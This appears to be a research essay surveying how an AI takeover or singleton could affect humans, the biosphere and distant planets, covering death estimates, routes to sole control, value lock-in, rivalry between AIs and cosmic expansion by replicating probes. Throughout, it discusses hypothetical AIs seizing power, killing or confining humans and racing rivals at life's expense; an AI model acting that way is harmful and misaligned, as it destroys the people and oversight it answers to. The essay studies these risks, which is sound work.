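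Levin expects either very few people to die or nearly everyone. People who saw that the oceans were going to boil would fight back, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down, but if they fail, deaths can rise very fast. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

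Levin gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures in which no AI takes over, so the 29% isn't comparable with Greenblatt's 25%. If an AI does take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

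The argument about resistance is most convincing for an AI that is only slightly stronger than humanity. If Shulman is right that a secure singleton could easily guard everyone, it wouldn't have to exterminate people to prevent resistance. It could let billions die through neglect and keep the rest in shelters, which is the sort of middle outcome Levin considers unlikely.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone, but they don't give a percentage. They admit that their book's title isn't a claim of complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

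All of these estimates are about people. In Greenblatt's scenario, an AI with a slight motive to keep humans alive could do so by putting them in shelters and letting the oceans boil. The chance that the Earth stays habitable after a takeover is therefore probably well below the 75% chance he gives humans of avoiding extinction.

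## Whether one controller is worse for life than many competitors

Greenblatt's estimates concern AIs that already hold effectively all power, whether one or several. The number matters because a singleton would lose almost nothing by waiting. If it cared even slightly about people or whales, it could move its factories off the Earth first. An AI with rivals might lose much of its share to one that didn't wait. But a singleton that didn't care would have nobody to stop it.

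### Ways to reach sole control

Bostrom gives several reasons for thinking a singleton is more likely than not. People have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and now also have international organisations. If the trend continues, it ends in a single world order. Better surveillance and reliable lie detectors would make such an order easier to run. Countries might agree to it after a disaster, as they set up the League of Nations and the United Nations after the two world wars. Or one group might make a breakthrough in AI and use its lead to stop anyone else catching up.

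The historical trend is weak evidence for the last step to a world state, because groups have often merged to defend themselves against outsiders, and a world state would have none. A breakthrough in AI is a more direct route to a single controller, and the group that made it might not have to fight.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out how this could happen. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so if two grow at the same rate, one that is eight times the size of the other stays eight times the size. If machines could do all the work, an economy could use its output to build more workers, and a larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought models this as:

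Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%, with no trade or copying between them. By the time the others have nearly tripled their output, the leading bloc's output has grown nearly 200-fold and makes up 99% of the total. The formula gives infinite output at a finite date, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much.

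Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so the leading country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks the US share could reach about 70% if AI helped the country as much as industrialisation helped Britain. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

A coup would make this easier. The leading country would have to stop its companies from selling technology abroad, which would make it poorer for a while and probably be unpopular. A small group that had seized power, with obedient AIs running the government and the economy, could do it anyway.

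A single company would find it harder. The world's productive capital, such as factories and machines, is worth about $400 trillion. A company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of self-replicating equipment could overtake everyone else in nine months if the equipment doubled every month, because it would then have $512 trillion of equipment. Forethought originally thought this unlikely because it expected doubling to take about a year at first. In a later note it called this more plausible, assuming AI systems would already have greatly improved their own software.

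Space could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and others could catch up. But if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, the others together would have only a ninth as much, even if they matched its technology.

### Why power might stay divided

The objection that worries Forethought most is that a leader has to discover new technologies, while everyone else can copy them. Copying is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AIs might earn the most by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots would build more robots in Germany, and the US would have trouble keeping the technology to itself.

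A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying would get much harder once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and a human spy can't infiltrate a team of AIs in a data centre. The commenter concludes that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. This argument is convincing for leaks from a laboratory, but less so for robots and chips, which a rival could buy and take apart.

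A delay in copying matters more when growth is faster. If industry doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70% as much industry as the leader. If it doubles every week, the same rival has less than a sixty-millionth as much.

A winning coalition might also have trouble staying together. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that no bloc formed at all. But a bloc could hold together through a shared ideology or a commitment that AI made binding, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

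Forethought leaves out military responses, which may be the best reason to expect a balance of power. A nuclear-armed country about to become powerless would have a strong reason to threaten the leader while the threat still worked. Bostrom says that wider use of encryption could make it harder to establish a singleton that relies on central control. Several AIs developed at about the same time might also hold one another in check, at least until one gained a decisive advantage.

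### How long control could last

When a dictator dies, the successor often has different goals. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could remove this source of change. According to the paper, it would be feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values perfectly, and to build AI institutions that pursued those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

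A singleton could plausibly keep its goals from changing by storing copies of them. Suppose it stores nine copies and regularly corrects them by majority vote. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of an error in a particular place between checks, the chance that five or more copies are wrong there is about one in eight trillion. More copies would reduce that chance further.

Voting only protects against independent errors. If all nine copies misunderstand a new situation in the same way, they will agree on the mistake. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* identifies societies that stay stable for billions of years as a weak point in the blog's argument about the importance of this century, and describes the blog's main discussion of them as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues' claim that lock-in is feasible doesn't imply that most singletons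 would choose to lock in their goals or succeed in doing so.

If a single controller did take over, nothing outside it could correct its mistakes. Bostrom points out that when a state adopts a ruinous policy, people can leave, other states can overtake it or intervene, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. Recovery from environmental damage can also depend on other countries. If one country destroys its wetlands, birds from another can recolonise them once the policy changes. If a single controller destroyed the last wetlands, there would be nowhere for the birds to come from. Bostrom notes, however, that a good controller might deliberately keep a variety of societies to guard against its own errors.

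### How far control reaches

Even a singleton that lasted forever couldn't supervise everything its probes reached. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) calculates how much of an expanding civilisation could ever send a signal home. He measures distance in coordinates that expand with space, so galaxies keep roughly the same positions. In these coordinates, light leaving now can eventually travel about 16.6 billion light years.

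If v is the probes' speed as a fraction of the speed of light, a probe that never stops can reach a distance of vD. That is the final radius of the civilisation. But a settlement founded at the very edge would have no time left to report back. Light could have travelled R/v in the time it takes a probe to reach distance R, and the signal home has to cover another R. Both have to fit within D:

R/v + R = D

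R = vD / (1 + v)

Dividing this by the final radius vD leaves 1/(1 + v). Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the final volume that can report home is:

1 / (1 + v)³

When v is close to 1, this is (1/2)³, or 1/8. The other 7/8 of the volume, everything beyond half the final radius, can never send a message home. At about 26% of the speed of light, half the volume can't.

The limit is tighter if the machine has materials sent back. If they return at the same speed v, the trip home also takes R/v, so the maximum R falls from vD to vD/2. Whatever the value of v, materials from 7/8 of the volume reachable one way cannot arrive within D.

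Bostrom argued that a superintelligence concerned only with its home planet would still have reasons to harvest the rest of the cosmos. Olson agrees only up to the distance from which harvested resources could still reach home, and puts the benefit beyond it at exactly zero. Guard posts beyond that distance wouldn't help either, because an enemy still that far away when the guards arrived would also be too late to reach home. A singleton concerned only with its home planet would therefore leave up to 7/8 of its possible domain alone, and any wet, rocky planets there would stay as habitable as they were.

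This wouldn't restrain a machine whose goal is to have paperclips everywhere, even in places it could never get information about. It also wouldn't stop an expansion in which each colony had its own reasons for settling the next galaxy. Olson points out that such an expansion could continue even if the colonists' goals changed, because it only requires someone at each stage to want to expand further.

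Governing the nearer part would still be slow. Olson calculates that a settlement in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70 messages with us before the expansion of space cut off contact, and each would take at least 230 million years to arrive. If a civilization expanded at close to the speed of light, settlements in only 1/27 of its final volume could send a question home and get an answer. Settlements in galaxies held together by gravity, such as the Milky Way and its neighbours, could stay in contact indefinitely.

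A singleton spanning billions of galaxies would therefore have to settle its policies before its probes left. Anders Sandberg makes a similar point about people in the interview *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). A signal can now get from any person to any other in about a seventh of a second, but our descendants may eventually be too far apart to coordinate. He thinks we might therefore want to decide beforehand some things that should be true for all of them.

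### Racing for the stars

If the colonists shared no rules, competition might decide how they behaved. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models colonies that settle a star, build up resources and launch probes towards new stars. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, so it belongs to whoever lands first. At the frontier, where nearly every star is still free, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is:

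G = R / (C × A)

R is the resources it has for launching probes, C is the resources needed to launch each probe, and A is the number it has to launch for one to survive the journey.

Suppose each colony at the frontier founds three new colonies on average. Some colonists could leave sooner or build faster probes, and even if they founded fewer colonies as a result, they could still grow in number while pulling ahead of everyone else. Their descendants would then make up the frontier. This continues until G, the average number of new colonies each colony founds, falls to one, because colonists who gave up any more successors for speed would shrink in number. By then, each colony may be launching a huge number of probes, of which only one on average survives to found another colony.

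If colonists fall behind and keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry to catch up, so they don't stay to build lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched".

Colonists in a hurry might still leave some planets habitable. Hanson suggests that enclosing a star might take too long to be worthwhile for them. They might take the easiest materials from a few asteroids and leave, and sunlight would then still reach the planets. The model also predicts that they would miss some stars altogether.

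How much the colonists would leave behind, however, depends on which resources support fast growth. Colonists in the model abandon a resource when it supports only slow growth. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury multiplies the number of solar collectors several hundred times every five years. If that works, a swarm of collectors might be among the fastest-growing investments available, and even a very impatient colonist would stay to build one. A slower second wave could also use what the first left behind. Because the volume a wave covers grows with the cube of its speed, a second wave travelling at 79% of the first's speed from the same place would eventually cover about half as much volume.

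Bostrom lists this race among the problems a singleton could solve, but the singleton would have to act early. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), an email about his model, Hanson explains that colonists without property rights already travel at the fastest speed they can sustain. The resources needed to catch anyone who gets ahead of the colonization wave therefore rise roughly exponentially with their lead. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) argues that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

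*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) questions whether selection would have enough time to work. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so the fastest have many generations in which to replace the rest. Probes that travel much further before stopping go through only a few generations, and their behaviour may stay close to what the first launchers intended. A civilisation that sent probes directly from home to distant galaxies might avoid the wildfire without any policing.

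A singleton could prevent a wasteful race to colonize space, but if it were indifferent to life, it would keep the saved resources for itself. It could expand patiently and enclose every star, including those that hurried colonists would have ignored. That would be worse than the race Hanson describes for life that might have arisen on distant planets.

### Competition without consciousness

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) raises a different worry, that competition could eliminate conscious minds while intelligence and technology kept advancing. Evolution favours whatever leaves the most copies. In the past this produced creatures that enjoy music and conversation, but it may not keep doing so, especially once minds can run on computers and copy themselves quickly.

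He describes two ways it could happen. Digital minds might replace parts of themselves with specialised programs that do the same job better, until the whole is very capable but no longer conscious. Or they might stay conscious but lose everything we would value about their lives, because minds that only work would outcompete those that spend time on friendship, jokes or art.

A singleton could prevent this by changing which minds succeed. For example, it could tax minds that do nothing but work and copy themselves, and support those that lead fuller lives. Bostrom argues that in some circumstances only worldwide coordination would be enough, since any region that opted out could outgrow the others.

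It is hard to say how strong the pressure would be, because nobody knows whether consciousness takes extra computing power or comes with certain kinds of thinking anyway. The pressure would also have limited time to act, since growing from one star to all the galaxies in the reachable universe takes only about 71 doublings. Suppose one group puts everything into growth, while another uses 1% of its output for enjoyment and so completes 1% fewer doublings. If both keep what they gain, the second group still ends up with about 61% as much as the first. It could do better by postponing most of its enjoyment until there was nothing left to claim.

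Competitors have a fair chance of keeping some worthwhile lives, provided they respect one another's property. If the faster group can seize what the slower one has, or claims each new star first, the slower group could lose everything even if it is only 1% slower.

This argument gives no reason to expect the biosphere to survive. A singleton designed to keep digital minds happy and conscious might still turn the Earth into computers to run them on. Competing companies that harvest timber and fish would at least have a reason to keep forests and oceans alive, though only while living things were the best source of those products.

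### Rivals on one planet

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. A delay of a few days would barely reduce what AIs as a group can get from the universe, but it could greatly reduce one AI's share if its rivals didn't wait. Each AI might therefore be unwilling to slow down to protect the Earth, even if doing so would take little from the group as a whole.

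Suppose two equally strong AIs are expanding, their industries double every year, and one pauses for a month to keep the Earth livable. If their final shares match their industrial strength when the pause ends, the AI that paused gets about 48.6% instead of 50%, a loss of nearly 3% of what it would have had. A singleton that waited a month would lose one part in 66 billion, so having a rival makes the loss from the delay almost two billion times as large. If industry doubled every week, a four-week pause would cut the pausing AI's share to about 6%.

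An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources to save people would do so if it were alone but would abandon them if it had a rival, even one that cared about people just as much.

They could avoid this by agreeing to wait together, since neither would fall behind the other. They would need a way to check for cheating, perhaps by inspecting each other's software and factories. If they could also enforce the agreement, they would have solved the kind of global coordination problem that Bostrom associates with singletons, while remaining separate agents with separate goals.

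Waste heat creates a similar problem even in peacetime. Suppose ten AIs each release 2 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. In Balbi and Lingam's model, the total of 20 watts per square metre warms the planet by about 5.9 °C. If one AI closed all its factories on Earth, the warming would fall only to about 5.3 °C, so each AI might keep its factories running even if it wanted a cooler planet.

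Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could soon gain a decisive advantage over the rest. He and Christiano disagree about how leads grow, as do Forethought and its critics. Even a short conflict could kill everyone if it involved nuclear or biological weapons. People would still be in danger after the conflict if the winner was completely indifferent to them, as Soares fears. Christiano thinks such an indifferent AI is possible but less likely than conflict to cause extinction.

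Having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one of them cares about life, but also that at least one makes the Earth uninhabitable. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10% chance of caring, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. That AI might defend the Earth or offer the others something in return for leaving it alone. A single careless AI could still heat the atmosphere or block the Sun. If each of the ten independently has a 90% chance of not doing this, the chance that none of them does is only 35%, compared with 90% for a single AI with the same odds.

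Having many controllers is safer than having one if any one of them can protect the planet, but more dangerous if any one of them can ruin it. An attacker seems to have the advantage, because the whole planet shares one atmosphere. AIs trained in similar ways would also probably share many of the same faults, so ten of them might be little more likely than one to include an AI that cares about life, and they would still have reasons to race each other.

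### Four kinds of control compared

The fate of the Earth depends on who is in control as well as how many controllers there are. A single controller could be an AI that is indifferent to living things, an AI that cares about some of them, or a group of people who control AI.

| Who is in control | The biosphere | Humans | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent singleton | Dies if the singleton wants the Earth's energy or materials | Die unless they are useful or someone else rewards the singleton for sparing them | Exist only if they are useful, with no protection from suffering |
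| Caring singleton | Survives if the singleton values nature itself, but may die if it values only people | Probably survive, though perhaps in shelters, as uploads or in an altered form | Could be numerous and live well if the singleton counts them as people |
| Human-run singleton | Probably survives on Earth while its rulers want a living planet | Survive as a species, but may have no way to remove bad rulers | Could have full rights or none, depending on one set of rulers |
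| Competitors | Survives only if they can agree on limits and enforce them | Face the greatest danger during a conflict, but may survive under a stable agreement | Multiply wherever they are profitable, and may lose leisure or even consciousness |

Whatever their morals, human rulers with living bodies need air, water and food, so unlike machines, they can't let the whole planet become uninhabitable. They might still decide that a few large parks were enough. This constraint would disappear if they uploaded themselves, or moved into sealed habitats and stopped caring what happened outside. Their need for one living planet also wouldn't protect any others.

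A single controller makes the outcome for digital minds more extreme. It could give all of them legal protection, or treat them all as disposable software with no way to escape. With many controllers, some digital minds might escape to a place that treated them better, if anyone there had the resources to take them in. But competitors under pressure to cut expenses might prefer to copy their most obedient digital workers and switch off the rest.

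## How far the effects could spread beyond the solar system

A singleton could ruin the Earth without affecting any planet around another star. To harm those planets, it would have to send something to them, and the amount of harm would depend on what that object did when it arrived. Even travel between galaxies might take surprisingly little energy.

### Six hours of sunlight

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, solar collectors made from Mercury's metal would power launchers that fire probes at every galaxy within reach.

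Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other machines from the materials it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg give the replicator a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and its arms. They point out that an acorn, which can weigh one gram, is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a huge factory for making more acorns. Storing the instructions needn't add much weight, since a gram of diamond could in theory hold about 20 times one estimate of all the data humanity has stored.

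Most of the probe is fuel, because it has to stop at the other end. If m₁ is the mass of the replicator and Δv is the speed it has to lose, the probe's starting mass is:

m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(Δv/c) / s]

Here c is the speed of light and s is the rocket's effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c, which is about 0.04 for a fission rocket. To stop from half the speed of light, a probe with a 30-gram payload must then weigh 31 tonnes, about a million times as much as the payload. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 35 tonnes.

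| How the probe stops | Launch mass | Launch speed | Galaxies targeted | Probes per galaxy | Launch time using all the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

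*Eternity in six hours* takes its title from the time needed to launch its probes if they carry fusion rockets. Each of the about 1.5 billion probes needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules, for a total of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the collectors turn a third of that into usable power and the launchers lose half of what they receive, 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts go into the probes, and launching them all takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours. Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which works only for very distant galaxies.

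Six hours is only the time needed to supply the energy. Building the collectors would take 31 years in the same plan, and the longest journeys would take billions of years.

On arrival, the replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself and builds a new set of collectors around a star. It then launches probes at the other stars in that galaxy at almost the same time. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations of replicators could claim nearly every star within reach. Probes could spread through the Milky Way in the same way soon after the first launches. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) cites estimates that replicating probes would take between 4 million and 300 million years to fill a galaxy.

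### What the plan takes for granted

Nobody has built a machine of any size that can copy itself from raw rock. As an upper limit, Armstrong and Sandberg use a 500-tonne replicator that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would take 500 years to copy itself. With a payload that heavy, the launches would use all the Sun's output for about 750 to 11,400 years. That would be a serious commitment for people, but the delay would matter little to a patient machine.

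The fission rocket also has to be 90% as efficient as theory allows, and Armstrong and Sandberg say that present reactor designs could reach just over 50%. By their equation, a rocket at 50% would have to weigh about 3,400 tonnes instead of 35. But the launches would still take only about two days, so the plan could work even if the rocket were much less efficient than assumed.

Dust is a more awkward problem. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit the probe with the energy of a hand grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is:

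R = exp(d × A × ρ)

d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies R comes to about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. With ten times as much dust it would be more than 700 trillion. They say that this would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Their formula is less discouraging, because a galaxy a tenth as far away as the farthest ones would still need only about 31 probes.

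They also assume that a probe can fold up until its front measures one square centimetre. A 35-tonne probe made of solid uranium would have to be a needle more than 18 kilometres long. A probe with a more practical shape would hit far more dust, so it would need good shielding or a shorter journey.

Splitting a trip into shorter journeys adds little distance. Olson (2017) tested this in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, using a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies and probes that could travel at most 60 million light years before stopping to build the next generation. The best routes averaged 1.1% longer than a straight line. A machine that expanded this way could replace damaged probes at every stop. But it would need well over a hundred generations of probes to cross the region it could reach at half the speed of light, so its goals would have more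 chances to change than they would over two or three generations.

Stops slow expansion between stars much more than expansion between galaxies. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that the speed of an expanding front depends on both the speed of the spacecraft and the time it takes to harvest energy. Suppose probes travel ten light years at a tenth of the speed of light, then spend 500 years making copies. The trip takes 100 years, so the stop cuts the front's speed to a sixth of what it would be without stopping. Between galaxies, a journey of 60 million light years at half the speed of light takes 120 million years, and even a stop of a million years would add less than 1%.

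The replicator must also still work when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that if a payload can stay inert between stars, it can probably stay inert between galaxies. I find this the least convincing part of the plan. At half the speed of light, it takes less than nine years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and about five million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Surviving the first trip would be little evidence that a probe could survive the second. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) makes the more optimistic argument that robotic craft could reach other galaxies at about a tenth of the speed of light with technology that exists or that known physics would let us develop.

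Carl Sagan and William Newman raised a different objection to replicating probes. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they calculated that the descendants of one probe, growing exponentially, could turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies within two million years. They argued that any species clever enough to build the probe would see the danger and decide against it. This might restrain people, but a machine seeking the galaxy's mass would only have to worry about whether the copies stayed loyal.

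Expansion might also be patchy. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) surveys models in which colonists leave large regions empty because they have a limited range or find some worlds not worth settling. Kipping thinks machines would reject fewer worlds than living settlers would. A singleton that launched directly at every galaxy would also avoid the gaps that form when some colonies stop expanding and no others go around them.

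### A billion years at half the speed of light

Suppose a singleton launches its probes today, and they keep moving at half the speed of light relative to the galaxies they pass. If space weren't expanding, they would be 500 million light-years away after a billion years.

Space does expand, so it helps to measure how far the probes get by where the galaxies are now. Let a(t) be the size of the universe compared with today, and v the speed of the probes. The present distance of the galaxies they have reached is:

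r = ∫ v dt / a(t)

Over the next billion years, the scale factor of the universe, a(t), rises from 1 to about 1.07, and the average of 1/a(t) is 0.967. Probes travelling at half the speed of light for that long would reach galaxies whose present distance, r, is half of 0.967 billion light years, or about 483 million light years. When the probes arrive, those galaxies will be about 517 million light years from the probes' starting point, because the space behind the probes will have stretched too.

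Kipping uses a round figure of one galaxy per hundred cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years). At that density, the probes would have passed about 136,000 galaxies, only about a tenth fewer than if the universe were not expanding.

The expansion of the universe makes much more difference later. After ten billion years, probes travelling at half the speed of light would have reached a radius of about 3.7 billion light years, instead of the 5 billion they would have reached without expansion. The volume would be 40% of what it would otherwise have been. By Olson's figures, these probes can never get beyond 8.35 billion light years, half as far as light could.

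Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would reach about 4 billion light years at the same launch speed, because they coast the whole way and gradually slow down relative to the galaxies around them. A machine that relaunched at each stop would therefore reach nearly nine times the volume.

Gravity holds the 55 or so galaxies of the Local Group together, so the expansion of space will never carry them out of reach, and even a very slow-moving machine could eventually get to them all. Ord estimates that travel to neighbouring groups will become impossible in about 150 billion years.

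### Reached but still habitable

These volumes show how far probes could spread, not how many planets would die, since a probe's arrival doesn't kill anything. Kipping's model treats a galaxy as lost once the front passes over it, and Kipping describes its habitability as nullified. But he also says that this needn't mean literal sterilisation, only that the region stops producing observers like us. That may be enough for a calculation about observers, but the model would count a region as lost even if it were still full of life, for example if probes left the forests alone but prevented anybody from building a radio.

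| What the agent does | Life already there | New life |
|---|---|---|
| Encloses every star | Surface life dies in the dark, though microbes deep underground might survive | Very unlikely on the surface, perhaps possible where there is water and chemical energy |
| Encloses some stars | Dies around those stars and survives around the others | Still possible around the stars it leaves alone |
| Keeps only a few probes in each system | Survives unless the probes interfere | Still possible, but the probes could prevent it or limit what it becomes |

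Enclosing every star wouldn't necessarily destroy the planets. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors use less than 0.1% of the solar system's planetary mass, so a machine that took only energy could leave most planets intact but dark, while one that also took matter would dismantle them. Either way, enclosing every star is the only one of the three policies that would make nearly all of the region the machine reached unfit for life on the surface.

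A machine could occupy a galaxy while using very few of its stars. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an agent trying to stay hidden in the Milky Way could enclose one of the galaxy's about 250 billion stars, or put smaller collectors on planets in perhaps a dozen systems, and still get enough energy to send probes to all the others.

If the stars it uses are no more or less suitable for life than the rest, we can estimate the damage by multiplying two fractions:

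share of habitability lost = share of the region reached × share of stars used there

An agent expanding at half the speed of light could reach (1/2)³, or 12.5%, of what it could reach at light speed. If it enclosed every star there, it would end the prospects of surface life in that 12.5%. If it enclosed 1% of those stars, the loss would be 0.125%. If it enclosed one star per galaxy, the loss would matter only to those living near an enclosed star.

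*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes an expansion that involves little more than the presence of probes. Each probe weighs about 10 kg and builds two or three more from local materials, until after a few million years there are between a million and a billion of them. Even a billion would weigh only ten million tonnes, about as much as a rocky asteroid 200 metres across. Making them wouldn't deprive any biosphere of sunlight or materials.

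A machine's choice of policy would largely depend on why it expands. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it has a use for every star. But Armstrong and Sandberg also describe civilisations that expand to stop others from doing so, or to stop their own dissidents from escaping. Those civilisations might not want to use the galaxies they reach, and would need only "police probes" that stayed out of sight and prevented unauthorised changes.

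Mere presence could be temporary, however. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Sandberg suggests that advanced civilisations may be waiting for the universe to get colder. Computing takes less energy in the cold, so by waiting more than a trillion years they might get about 10³⁰ times as much computing from the same fuel. They would post guards in the meantime, but might not bother to put out the stars. A star turns only about 0.5% of its mass into light and heat over its lifetime, and stopping this could take more energy than it would save. Planets could then stay habitable for as long as their stars kept shining. However, according to a note on the interview's page, a later paper strongly disputes the physics behind this idea. If waiting gains nothing, a machine that uses energy for computing has no reason to leave the sunlight unused.

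### Meeting another expanding civilisation

Without rivals, the volume a singleton can eventually hold is proportional to the cube of its expansion speed, so at a tenth of the speed of light it could hold about a thousandth of what it could at nearly light speed. Olson (2017) models what happens when another civilisation reaches some galaxies first. He assumes that both civilisations expand at the same speed, that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and that they neither share nor fight.

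Suppose we were about to launch probes when we saw another civilisation just starting to expand, three billion light years away. The light we saw would have left three billion years ago, so if its probes travel at 90% of light speed, they would already have covered 2.7 billion light years. If ours travelled at the same speed, we would meet them halfway across the remaining 0.3 billion, so we could go only 150 million light years in that direction. If both travelled at half the speed of light, the remaining gap would be 1.5 billion light years, and we could go 750 million.

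| Speed of both civilisations | Our final volume compared with having no rival |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 35% |
| 75% | 16% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

These percentages come from Olson's volume formula. The latecomer's absolute volume increases with probe speed up to about 75% of light speed. Beyond that, extra speed helps the earlier civilisation so much that the latecomer ends up with less. The final volume would differ by only about a factor of two between seeing the other civilisation just outside our own supercluster (the much larger structure that contains the Local Group) and seeing it eight billion light years away.

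Two earlier civilisations could surround us, which Olson calls being "trapped". If both were three billion light years away and at right angles in the sky, we would run into one of them in every direction at any speed above about 76% of light speed. If they were on opposite sides, 29% would be enough. His examples somewhat understate how easily a latecomer could be trapped, because they leave out rivals whose light hasn't arrived yet.

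Where two expanding civilisations meet, a boundary between them doesn't protect the planets on either side. If both enclose every star they reach, life loses more of the universe than it would to only one of them. Life benefits only if one civilisation wants to leave living worlds alone and claims them before the other does. An indifferent superintelligence expanding from Earth could therefore do less damage if a civilisation that spares living worlds had started earlier.

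### What happens to whoever is already there

An expanding machine would rarely reach a planet while it had a young industrial civilisation. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has had industry for roughly 200 years, so a probe that arrived at a random moment in that history would have had about one chance in 22 million of finding factories. For most of that time the only life here was microbes, which can't bargain or make threats. Most planets with life would therefore survive only if the machine had its own reasons to spare them.

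If there is a civilisation beyond the solar system, the superintelligence might see it as a source of materials, a threat, or both. In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane extends instrumental convergence to advanced alien civilisations, expecting any of them to seek survival and resources. That doesn't settle what such a civilisation would do to us, since it could often secure its survival and get resources without killing anyone.

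In the "deadly probes" scenario, replicators seek out young civilisations and wipe them out. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) analysed this scenario with game theory in *Hunters in the dark*, a poster for the Royal Astronomical Society's National Astronomy Meeting. The incentive to strike is that a young civilisation might be only decades away from launching its own probes. If sparing it carried a one-in-a-million chance of losing half of four billion galaxies, the expected loss would be 2,000 galaxies, vastly more than its home star is worth.

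But this assumes that there are still galaxies for the newcomer to take. Once the older civilisation has probes everywhere, the newcomer would gain very little by escaping, and local guards could stop it without killing everybody. Armstrong and Sandberg think easy expansion makes the deadly probes scenario less likely for another reason. A civilisation that wanted to kill young ones could easily have put probes in every system, and it would have overlooked very few. We are still here, and nothing about our location suggests that it would have missed us.

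*Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* argues that aliens who realised that other technological civilisations were possible would have to colonise every planet they could reach as a defence. According to the paper, only centuries separate a "scientific civilization" from one that can send spacecraft to other solar systems. If we detected even one scientific civilisation, it concludes, "we are not long for this world". I think colonisation isn't the only defence, because a guard in each system would be enough to detect a rival and wouldn't have to settle the planets.

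The victims also couldn't count on hunting down the machines. Sagan and Newman suggested that some civilisations might build probes that prey on replicators, but Kipping reports that Duncan Forgan found in a 2019 study that such predators generally wouldn't meaningfully reduce their numbers.

The same paper on reaching M31 considers whether intelligent beings could be rebuilt from digital data, which would let small probes settle distant planets. If so, a machine could also record the inhabitants of a planet it found, keep them as digital minds and use the planet for something else. Sandberg remarks that a civilisation that had seen a hundred spiral galaxies and a hundred elliptical ones would find few surprises in the next. An inhabited world might be one of the few places still worth studying, but the machine could destroy it once it had detailed records.

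A civilisation confined to one planet would have little to offer a superintelligence that it couldn't take. An expanding civilisation that met an expanding superintelligence at a boundary would be in a much better position to trade, because each would hold resources that the other could seize only by fighting. Olson suggests that a singleton with a simple goal might behave predictably enough for game theory to describe such encounters.

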